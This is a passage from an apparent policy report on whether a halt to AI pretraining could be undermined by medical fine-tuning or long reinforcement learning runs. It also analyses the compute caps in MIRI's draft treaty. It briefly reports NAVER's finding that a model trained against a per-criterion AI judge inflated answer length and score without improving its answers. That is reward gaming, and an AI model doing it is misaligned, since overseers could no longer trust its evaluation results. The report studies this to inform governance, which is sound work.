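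Other developers applied the same method to medicine, using journal articles and clinical guidelines, and usually reported gains. Jeong, Garg and colleagues checked those gains in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) by comparing seven medical language models with the exact general models they came from. A model's score depends on how a question is worded, and a prompt that suits the medical model can make its base look worse than it is. So they tuned the prompts for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of wording and worked examples and keeping the one that did best on a separate set of questions. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

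The medical models beat their base models in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 per cent and lost in 38.2 per cent. Only one, BioMistral-7B, improved consistently, and its base model was weak. Giving every model the same fixed prompt made the medical models look better than they were.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models' pretraining may already have included much of the relevant medical text. That would also explain the contrast with Minerva, because PaLM's pretraining had not included the papers and mathematical web pages used to train Minerva. Continued pretraining seems to add most when the base model has not already been trained on the material.

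### What later comparisons found

More recent medical models also use distillation and reinforcement learning, and they do better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and found that the medical models tended to outperform their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models were also more likely to depart from the requested answer format, so the team wrote a grading program that accepted correct answers in other forms.

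The benefit of medical fine-tuning seems to shrink as models grow. Google's MedGemma models are medical versions of its general Gemma 3 models. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that the MedGemma model with 4 billion weights beat its general counterpart in most specialties. The MedGemma model with 27 billion weights beat its counterpart in some specialties but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

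A newer general model can outperform an older one that has had medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the smaller MedGemma scored about 17 per cent higher than its base model in relative terms, but that Qwen3-8B, with no medical tuning, had the highest average of all models tested. During a halt, newer general models would stop arriving, so medical training would become more valuable by comparison.

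MedGemma also lost some general ability. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google made the 27-billion-weight text model by repeating Gemma 3's post-training with medical material added. The score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, rose from 74.9 to 87.7 per cent, although MedGemma used extra computation when answering. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, fell from 67.5 to 60.2.

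### KMed-31B: a medical model with before-and-after general tests

KMed-31B, which the South Korean company NAVER described in November 2026, provides better evidence on transfer. NAVER started from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, a finished general model, and repeated the recipe on Qwen3.8-27B. The recipe covers four kinds of task, three of which have reference answers: exam questions with options, exam questions without options, and published cases in which the model must name the diagnosis. NAVER trained a specialist model on each with reinforcement learning.

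The fourth kind is consultation, where a patient or doctor asks for advice and many replies could be acceptable. The specialist model for consultation was first trained to imitate 50,000 replies from another model, Kimi K3, and then by reinforcement learning with an AI judge. The specialists were then used to train a single student model by grading its answers token by token, much as in Xiaomi's training.

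With reasoning switched on, KMed-31B scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors, compared with 23.8 for its base model. Its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests changed by less than 0.3 points. Fine-tuning made the model much better at consultation but did not noticeably increase the medical knowledge that exams test. In the version without reasoning, the score for taking account of the user's situation rose by 27 points, while accuracy rose by 9.

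NAVER also ran six general tests before and after the medical training. The results below are for Gemma without reasoning and Qwen with reasoning.

| Test (per cent) | Gemma 4 before | Gemma 4 after | Qwen3.8 before | Qwen3.8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 80.3 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic exam) | 85.1 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
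| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| BFCL-v3 (calling software functions) | 75.0 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

Qwen gained more than 8 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is striking for a run that trained only on medicine. Part of the gain may come from overlap, since the test includes biology and chemistry. It may also come from how NAVER combined the specialists. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes a grading signal that measures how much more likely a token is under a specialist than under a pretrained model. If the pretrained model has had no instruction training, that difference includes everything the specialist learned in general post-training as well as its medicine. Training on medical questions may therefore have reinforced the student's general reasoning habits. NAVER trained most versions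 only once, and its results do not separate these explanations.

### GPT-Rosalind: biology training on a frontier model

OpenAI's biology model starts from a much stronger base. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI "incrementally trained" it from GPT-5.5 on life-science data. The company has not said how much data it used, or whether the method was imitation, reinforcement learning or both. It also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and restricts access to approved organisations.

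| Test (per cent) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 44.1 | 53.3 |
| Predicting how changes affect lab experiments | 55.8 | 63.2 |
| Life-science research tasks | 58.8 | 63.4 |
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1 | 27.5 |
| Genomics data analysis | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Fixing errors in virology experiments | 53.7 | 51.2 |

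The gains are modest and uneven, even within biology. OpenAI did not specifically train the model on virology, and its virology score fell slightly, so training in one area of biology did not reliably help in another. Some of the gains may also come from fewer refusals, since a refused question scores zero. The system card does not report the refusal rates needed to check this.

OpenAI says the model's capabilities outside biology are comparable to GPT-5.5's but publishes no scores for them. It rated the model's cybersecurity skills at or below GPT-5.5's level. It reused its GPT-5.5 assessment for the ability to help improve AI systems, because it considered the added biology data unrelated to that ability. This assumes that biology training doesn't transfer, and a regulator would most need to check that assumption during a halt.

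### Facts, answer style and reasoning practice

Medical training might teach a model new facts, a new way of answering, or better habits of reasoning. These have different effects outside medicine, which helps explain these mixed results.

A small fine-tuning run is a poor way to add facts. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tried to teach commercial models new information through the companies' fine-tuning services. After 30 passes through the material, Google's Gemini models correctly answered at most 5 per cent of questions about new facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 22 per cent of clinical questions that depended on updated medical guidelines. OpenAI's models did better. Larger runs on unfamiliar text, like Minerva's, can teach more, but there is little reason to expect this kind of learning to transfer to other fields, because a fact about a drug dose is of little use in contract law.

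Some of the medical knowledge that models appear to have is memorised exam text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce 30 consecutive tokens of MedQA material. The rate was 18.2 per cent for PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model, and 3.8 per cent for a general Llama 2 chat model.

Training on answer style changes how a model uses what it already knows. It can teach a model to ask for missing details or to write like a radiologist. Google found that only one of its fine-tuning demonstrations, writing chest X-ray reports, strictly required imitation, because the model had to learn an unwritten reporting style. Learning a style can also raise scores sharply. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the score for describing whole pathology slides rose from 2.2 to 49.4, while the much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.2. The score measures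 overlap with the wording of the original report, and Google had used the same type of measure as a reward in training.

Training a model in a new style can hurt its performance even within medicine. After the imitation stage, NAVER's consultation specialist scored 5.6 points lower than its base on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard specialist questions. NAVER also cites another team's medical model, ConRub-Med, for which reinforcement learning with an AI judge raised the HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered MedXpertQA from 22.4 to 17.6. If training that improves consultation can make a model worse at medical exams, it's unlikely to bring large gains in unrelated fields.

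Practice on problems with checkable answers is more likely to transfer. Diagnosis requires a model to weigh evidence and rule out alternatives, as do chemistry and physics. NAVER removed the answer options from some of its exam questions because doing so had improved results on general science tests in an earlier project, Nemotron-CrossThink. That improvement fits the maths experiments, in which reinforcement learning often raised science scores. But nobody has yet run the matched comparison for medicine, in which copies of one model learn the same cases, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning.

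### Why laboratories and clinics supply fewer rewards

Huan and colleagues' maths run scored about 1.1 million attempts, and a computer can check a maths answer almost instantly. A laboratory testing 1,000 attempts a day would need more than three years to score as many. OpenAI describes biological experiments as "costly and iterative", with errors that compound. If each of ten steps works 80 per cent of the time, the experiment succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time, and researchers can't tell from the failure alone which step went wrong.

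Clinical care is slower still, because a treatment may take months or years to show its effect. The outcome also depends on the patient, and a doctor can't try sixteen treatments on the same person to see which works best.

Developers therefore use substitutes. Exam questions come with answers, but only eight of the 30 tests collected by Warner and colleagues include a separate set of training questions. Case reports record a diagnosis, but some revealed it in the description, so NAVER had another AI model rewrite all 13,092 of its cases. Google generated records of fictional patients and questions that a program could answer. Reinforcement learning on this data raised MedGemma 27B's score from 86.3 to 93.6 per cent, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. Much of the skill involved is finding and combining entries in a long record, which is useful in accounting or law as well as in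 a hospital.

AI judges are another substitute, but a model may learn to raise the judge's score without giving better answers. NAVER tried one judge that marked each criterion separately and another that gave a single overall rating. With separate marks, the model's answers grew to about twice the length, and its raw HealthBench Hard score reached 56.2, compared with 50.5 for the overall rating. After adjustment for length, the scores were 3.8 with separate marks and 31.9 with the overall rating. NAVER chose the overall rating. A developer who scaled up the version with separate marks would have obtained a much wordier model and a misleading score.

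### Should a halt exempt this work?

The case for an exemption, like the medical one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, rests on large expected benefits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from finding a drug target to US approval, and argues that better early choices improve every later step. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that one in ten drugs entering clinical trials wins approval, and that 300 million people with rare diseases are waiting for better treatments. Medical fine-tuning also has a more immediate use in hospitals, which often can't send patient data elsewhere. NAVER built KMed-31B so that hospitals could run a capable model on their own limited hardware.

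Almost all the evidence for these benefits comes from test scores. NAVER cautions that its results don't show how KMed-31B would perform in patient care. GPT-5.5 would remain available during a halt, so the relevant benefit for drug discovery is what Rosalind adds to it. So far, Rosalind scores a few points higher on most tests, sometimes using fewer tokens. Even with better early research, new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which take up much of the 10 to 15 years of drug development.

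Much useful fine-tuning, including Minerva's largest run, would fit under a cap of 10²³ FLOP without an exemption. NAVER combined its specialist models using only 51,200 answers. If those averaged 5,000 tokens, and generating, grading and training took 12 FLOP per weight for each token, the step used about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the cap. An exemption would matter mainly for much larger runs, whose medical benefits nobody has demonstrated, or under a cumulative rule that blocked all further training of a model already over the limit.

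The case against an exemption is that training on scientific reasoning amounts to general training. Qwen's gain on GPQA-Diamond supports this, subject to the doubts already described, and so does the content of the work. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a model that combines GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with stronger biology, and its genomics test requires the model to plan and carry out a long data analysis. A large reinforcement learning run on such tasks would involve a lot of programming practice, even if every dataset came from a biology laboratory.

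MedGemma's loss of general knowledge and Rosalind's uneven results are evidence against the claim that all medical or scientific training makes a model more capable in general. The concern that such training raises general capability is most convincing for long reinforcement learning runs on problems with checkable answers, and least convincing for training on bedside manner or the format of X-ray reports. An exemption for "medicine" would cover both kinds of training. Drafters could instead limit the exemption by method and size, and require developers to publish general test scores from before and after training, as NAVER did but OpenAI did not.

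## Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw out what the base model has?

Long reinforcement learning runs would weaken a halt most if their gains continued for years, and researchers disagree about whether the gains would last that long. Some think reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally, so the gains end once the model does those things every time. Others think a model can keep learning to solve problems it could not solve before.

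### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves problem A on 30 per cent of attempts and problem B on 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers the rate on B to zero. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

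| Attempts | Base model (per cent) | After reinforcement learning (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 |
| 16 | 57 | 50 |
| 256 | 96 | 50 |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but only the base model can ever solve both problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, coding and questions about images, using models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but their base models caught up with or overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The team also followed one run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems. The scores are percentages.

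| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Much of the later gain was on problems the model had already trained on. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. By then it had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so training on more problems might have reduced the losses at 256 attempts.

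The base models seem to succeed through valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 maths questions that a base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the AIME 2024 contest, a base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the version trained with reinforcement learning could solve. The team also argues that the base model would readily have written the trained model's solutions, but it checked this on only two problems.

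Other work has found similar losses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Invisible Leash?* that reinforcement learning can make existing successes more reliable while the model loses other correct solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B improved by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent with 64 attempts. On a 30-problem test, that fall would be a single problem.

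Even if the base model's pass@256 were a firm limit, a developer could gain a lot before reaching it. In Yue and colleagues' run, the trained model solved 28 per cent of new problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69 per cent in 256 attempts. This difference matters to users because many attempts help only if somebody can pick out the right answer.

Making a model more reliable on short steps can also let it complete longer tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish about one attempt in 70,000, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it would finish more than a third of its attempts. Training that only sharpened existing skills would seem to have added a new ability on the longer task.

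### Training that reaches new problems

Standard reinforcement learning teaches a model little about its hardest problems, because a problem provides no reward signal if every attempt fails. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that 16 attempts all fail is 85 per cent. With 512 attempts, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

NVIDIA tested whether longer training would help in its ProRL experiment, which ran for about 2,000 training steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*). The model had 1.5 billion weights but rivalled larger models on some tests, and the ProRL team reported that it had found solution strategies beyond those of its base model.

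Gains from this method levelled off after 3,000 steps in a later version of the ProRL model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training that model in two ways, one with 16 attempts per problem, as before, and one with 512.

| Training | Extra hours on 64 GPUs | Maths score | Code score | Logic and puzzle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3,000 steps | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
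| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the earlier plateau came from too little exploration, not a fundamental limit. Their result shows that a better method can restart progress. But 11,000 GPU-hours raised scores by only 1 to 2 points, and scores on some of the harder tests did not improve consistently with either method. The scores also measure success on a single attempt, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems given hundreds of attempts.

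A small amount of outside help can have a bigger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each problem in a set of maths problems to find the limit of what they could solve. They then chose 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, trained each model on a teacher's worked solutions, and followed with ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

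Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the version with teacher help raised it by 9.8. The five base models had left 538 problems unsolved between them, and 226 of these became solvable. The unsolved total fell by only 188 because the models could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before. Some baseline scores look suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved only 20 per cent of MATH500 problems in one attempt, so part of the improvement may come from presenting answers properly.

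Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from a stronger model raises a model's scores however many attempts it gets. During a halt, a company with a weaker model could still distill from a stronger one. The company with the strongest model would have no better model to distill from, but it could combine specialist models, as DeepSeek did, or pay human experts to write solutions.

The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion weights that its developers pretrained themselves. When they fine-tuned it on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions, its score at 32 attempts fell slightly during the reinforcement learning. When they skipped the worked solutions, its scores at 1 and 32 attempts both rose. Current frontier models have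 already been trained on many worked solutions, so the slight fall may be the more relevant result for them.

Results are more encouraging for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions in which the result of one search determines the next, such as the nationality of a film's director. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model could not and failed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. The difference was clearer when they compared the trained model with a copy fine-tuned on example searches. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copy could not, while the copy solved only one that the other model could not. The search training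 had no net effect on maths.

*KARL* (2026) reports a stronger result with a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, trained to find and use information. After three rounds of training, the better of the trained model's two attempts beat the best of the base model's 16. The base model might still catch up after hundreds of attempts, as base models did in Yue and colleagues' tests. The same doubt applies to Cursor's best-of-many result for Composer.

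### Combining skills the model already has

A model could also become more capable by combining known skills in new ways. For example, a model that can solve two maths problems separately may still fail when the second requires the numerical answer to the first.

Early results were discouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved separate maths skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not improve performance on problems that needed both.

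Models do better when they practise combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of existing problems joined together, then testing them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69 per cent accuracy on the chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning without the pairs. A model with 30 billion weights reached 78 per cent, compared with 58 per cent.

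*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it gave no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. An earlier study had found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills without such examples, and *Select and Improve* does not resolve the disagreement. Frontier models have seen many examples of multi-step work in pretraining, so the need for prior examples may be easy to meet in practice.

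### The shape of the gains

Khatri and colleagues studied how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including 100,000 for the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths. They measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the training set and found that an S-shaped curve fitted well:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

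C is the compute spent and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute needed to get halfway from the start to the ceiling, and B, an efficiency term, sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent, M is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1 (all invented). After 4,000 GPU-hours it scores 40 per cent. Quadrupling the compute three times raises the score to 52, then 57.6, then 59.4 per cent. If B were 2, the model would reach 57.6 per cent with a quarter as much compute, but its ceiling would be the same.

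Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. However, the formula always has a ceiling, and that ceiling applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems, so it is weak evidence of the most a developer could ever get from the same base weights.

Calculating the model's output probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. A different formula for turning rewards into weight updates also raised it, as did larger batches and a longer limit on each answer. Most other changes mainly affected efficiency. Once the team combined its best choices, removing any single one made little difference to the ceiling, so these gains don't simply add up.

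A larger base model had a much higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion weights per token, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A halt would stop developers from raising the ceiling by pretraining bigger models, but they could still make the other changes.

A cap on post-training compute would prevent long runs even for fairly small models. Each chip in this study can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that, the largest run used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the 10²³ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

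### How much a pass or fail can teach

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he estimates that for most of a pretraining run, each token of text provides about 3 bits of new information. A bit is the information in one fair coin toss.

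A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit per attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and at most a millionth of a bit per token for a long agent task, which might take a million tokens. An attempt reaches the 1-bit maximum only when the success rate is 50 per cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, failure is expected, so an attempt gives only about 0.08 bits on average.

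A reinforcement learning run with 100 billion rollout tokens, divided into attempts of 10,000 tokens, contains 10 million attempts and so at most 10 million bits of reward. Pretraining on the same number of tokens could provide 300 billion bits, 30,000 times as much.

Ord argues that reasoning models succeed because reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at single games but usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. He therefore expects reinforcement learning to bring fewer of the unplanned improvements that came with larger pretraining runs. If he is right, continued training on code would make a model much better at programming but little better at law or medicine. The transfer from maths to science in small models is some evidence against a strict version of this view, although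 answer format accounted for part of that transfer.

Ord lists several weaknesses in his own argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, a developer can give partial credit, and some bits are worth far more than others. A base model that knows ten ways to attack a problem needs only about 3.3 bits to identify the best one. The small amount of information therefore matters less if reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has, as Yue and colleagues believe.

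Developers can also give more detailed feedback. Xiaomi uses teacher models to grade every token the student model writes, and Cursor uses hints to show a model where it went wrong in a session. These methods avoid much of the problem Ord describes, but they need a teacher or a hint that already contains the right answer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that a model needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation when answering. He argues that such increases were possible only because developers started from a very low level, and will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of his reasoning about costs, but replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching a given level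 of capability falls fast. Cheaper computation would matter during a halt because it would make longer thinking affordable even if the weights never changed.

### Tasks, facts and compute

A developer who trained one base model for years would need a constant supply of harder tasks as the model mastered the old ones. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same set of about 52,000 problems, permanently dropping any that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time.

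Harder tasks also take longer to attempt. Interconnects put typical training attempts at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expected the next kinds of task to need 1 million to 100 million. At 10 FLOP per weight for each token, a model with 32 billion active weights that makes 16 attempts at each task, with 10 million tokens per attempt, would use about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per task. A cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow only about 2,000 such tasks.

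Interconnects was pessimistic about training directly on such long tasks, and suggested that agents had improved mostly by becoming more reliable at individual steps. Cursor has since trained Composer on whole coding sessions too long for the model to process at once. Developers can also make new tasks from old ones, as *Composition-RL* describes, or have existing models write them. The supply of tasks therefore limits training less in code and maths than in medicine.

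Outdated knowledge would be a growing problem in every field. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for using information well, but it doesn't automatically teach the model about news, laws or software that appeared after pretraining. A model can look up recent facts, and DeepSeek's results show how much search can help. But search is a poor substitute for broad familiarity with a new subject, because the model has to know what to look for. Continued pretraining on recent text would help more, but a halt on pretraining might forbid it.

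Compute becomes a limit once reinforcement learning is no longer small compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. A run 27 times as large would match the pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and Cursor says Composer's further training already used more compute than its base model's training. Some developers are therefore past the early stage that Epoch AI described for GPT-5, in which reinforcement learning takes little compute.

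A halt would free the chips that developers now use for pretraining. Suppose a developer that splits its training compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning moves all of it to reinforcement learning when the halt begins. A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that frontier training compute grows about twelvefold every two years. If that continued, the developer's reinforcement learning runs would be 24 times as large after two years. By Ord's estimate, that would improve the model about as much as letting it think five times as long.

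### Two years on the same base weights

People who think reinforcement learning draws out existing ability predict rapid early gains, then a plateau. After two years, the model would solve on its first attempt many of the problems its base model could solve in several hundred attempts. It would still fail at most problems the base model never solved, and might have lost the ability to solve a few that the base model solved rarely. Ord would add that most of the improvement would be in the fields the developer chose to train. Without search or newer text, the model's knowledge would also be two years further out of date.

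People who think reinforcement learning adds ability predict that the plateau would keep rising. Each time the model learned to solve a harder kind of problem, it would occasionally solve the next kind too, and it could learn from those successes. Progress would probably be uneven, jumping when the developer found a better method or a new source of tasks and slowing in between. After two years, the model would solve many problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. One reply to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that pretraining only has to reach the point where base models with reinforcement learning can automate AI research. If the developer's base model had reached that point by the time the halt began, the trained model could help find better methods, and its gains could speed up during the halt.

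## A draft treaty that caps further training of existing models

What a developer could achieve with two years of further training depends on how much training a halt allows. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is unusually specific about this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

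### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Pretraining is the first optimisation of a model's weights, before any adaptation to a task or field, and post-training is any later training run. Improving prompts doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't count as a training run.

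The draft's most important sentence for existing models classes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. If a company downloaded Kimi K2.5 after the agreement took effect and trained it on five trillion tokens of web text, that would be post-training whatever the company called it, and the lower of the draft's two limits would apply. This mostly removes the labelling problem that a pretraining-only halt would have.

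### The limits and the reasons for them

The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP require advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs require neither. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so using less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the count.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists, whereas a developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it. Because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, the team set the limits well below the training compute of 2025's models. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available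 when the agreement starts.

The treaty caps post-training separately because governments can't recall published model weights or stop people from using them. They could still prevent large modifications, because a large run needs many chips and the coalition would track chips. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes why there should be a cap, but not why it should be 10²³ FLOP rather than half or twice that.

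Because the old models stay in use, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on new ones would not make the best available AI less capable. The most capable models during the halt would probably be the strongest old ones, improved with up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training. The post-training cap therefore matters more than the limit on new models in determining whether capability keeps rising. Developers would also have a reason to finish the largest base model they can before the start date.

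### What 10²³ FLOP buys

For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, the usual formula gives:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is enough for 520 billion tokens of continued pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. If rollouts count toward the cap, reinforcement learning uses it up faster, because each token takes about 10 FLOP per active weight instead of 6.

| Active parameters | Tokens of text (6 FLOP per weight) | Tokens of rollouts (10 FLOP per weight) |
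|---|---|---|
| 15 billion (MiMo-V2-Flash) | 1.1 trillion | 670 billion |
| 32 billion (Kimi K2.5) | 520 billion | 310 billion |
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 450 billion | 270 billion |
| 100 billion (hypothetical) | 167 billion | 100 billion |

The cap is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is 0.5 per cent of the compute used to train the original GPT-4, estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed cap is therefore proportionally tightest for the largest models.

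The cap still allows a useful amount of training. Google's largest Minerva run would have fit within it, although a run of that size would probably add less to today's models, which have already had a lot of post-training. Composer 2's further training is estimated at 180 times the limit.

The cap restricts reinforcement learning on long tasks much more than on short ones. If rollouts count towards the cap and average 20,000 tokens, a model of Kimi's size could make 16 attempts at each of nearly a million short maths and coding problems. The same budget would cover only about 2,000 of the long agent tasks described earlier, which give a model practice at working independently.

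Cost would not prevent training up to the cap. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, so a run at the cap would cost roughly $100,000.

Nor would it take many chips. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. One H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them working flat out would need:

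10²³ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or 73 days

At a more ordinary 40 per cent of full speed, a post-training run at the cap would take six months. MIRI is reassured that the same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, since a run that long would be unprecedented and somebody might notice it. The post-training run would leave much less time for anyone to notice. It would legally require approval, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips.

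The draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which gives some protection. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 gigabytes. Ordinary training stores several more numbers for every weight, so fully retraining the largest of these models would not fit in that memory. Retraining a smaller model would fit, and so might a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

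### Ten small runs or one large one

The cap applies to "any post-training run", and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, stop, and start again from the result. After ten such runs, each within the cap, the model would have received nine times the compute the cap allows for one run.

Each of those rounds would need approval, so inspectors could stop the series. Runs just below 10²² FLOP are harder to control because the draft expressly allows them without oversight. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP use as much compute in total as the ten larger ones.

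The coalition could argue that a hundred runs in a row are one "computational process", or that the series breaks the general duty not to permit work that materially advances towards superintelligence. Either argument might succeed, but an explicit rule would be safer. The draft already has one for hardware, which bars states from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips among sites to escape monitoring. A similar rule for training could apply the cap to the total post-training a model has received since the agreement began. Regulators would then need a record of which earlier models each model was built from, which developers may not volunteer, as Cursor's silence about Kimi showed.

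### Rollouts and borrowed data

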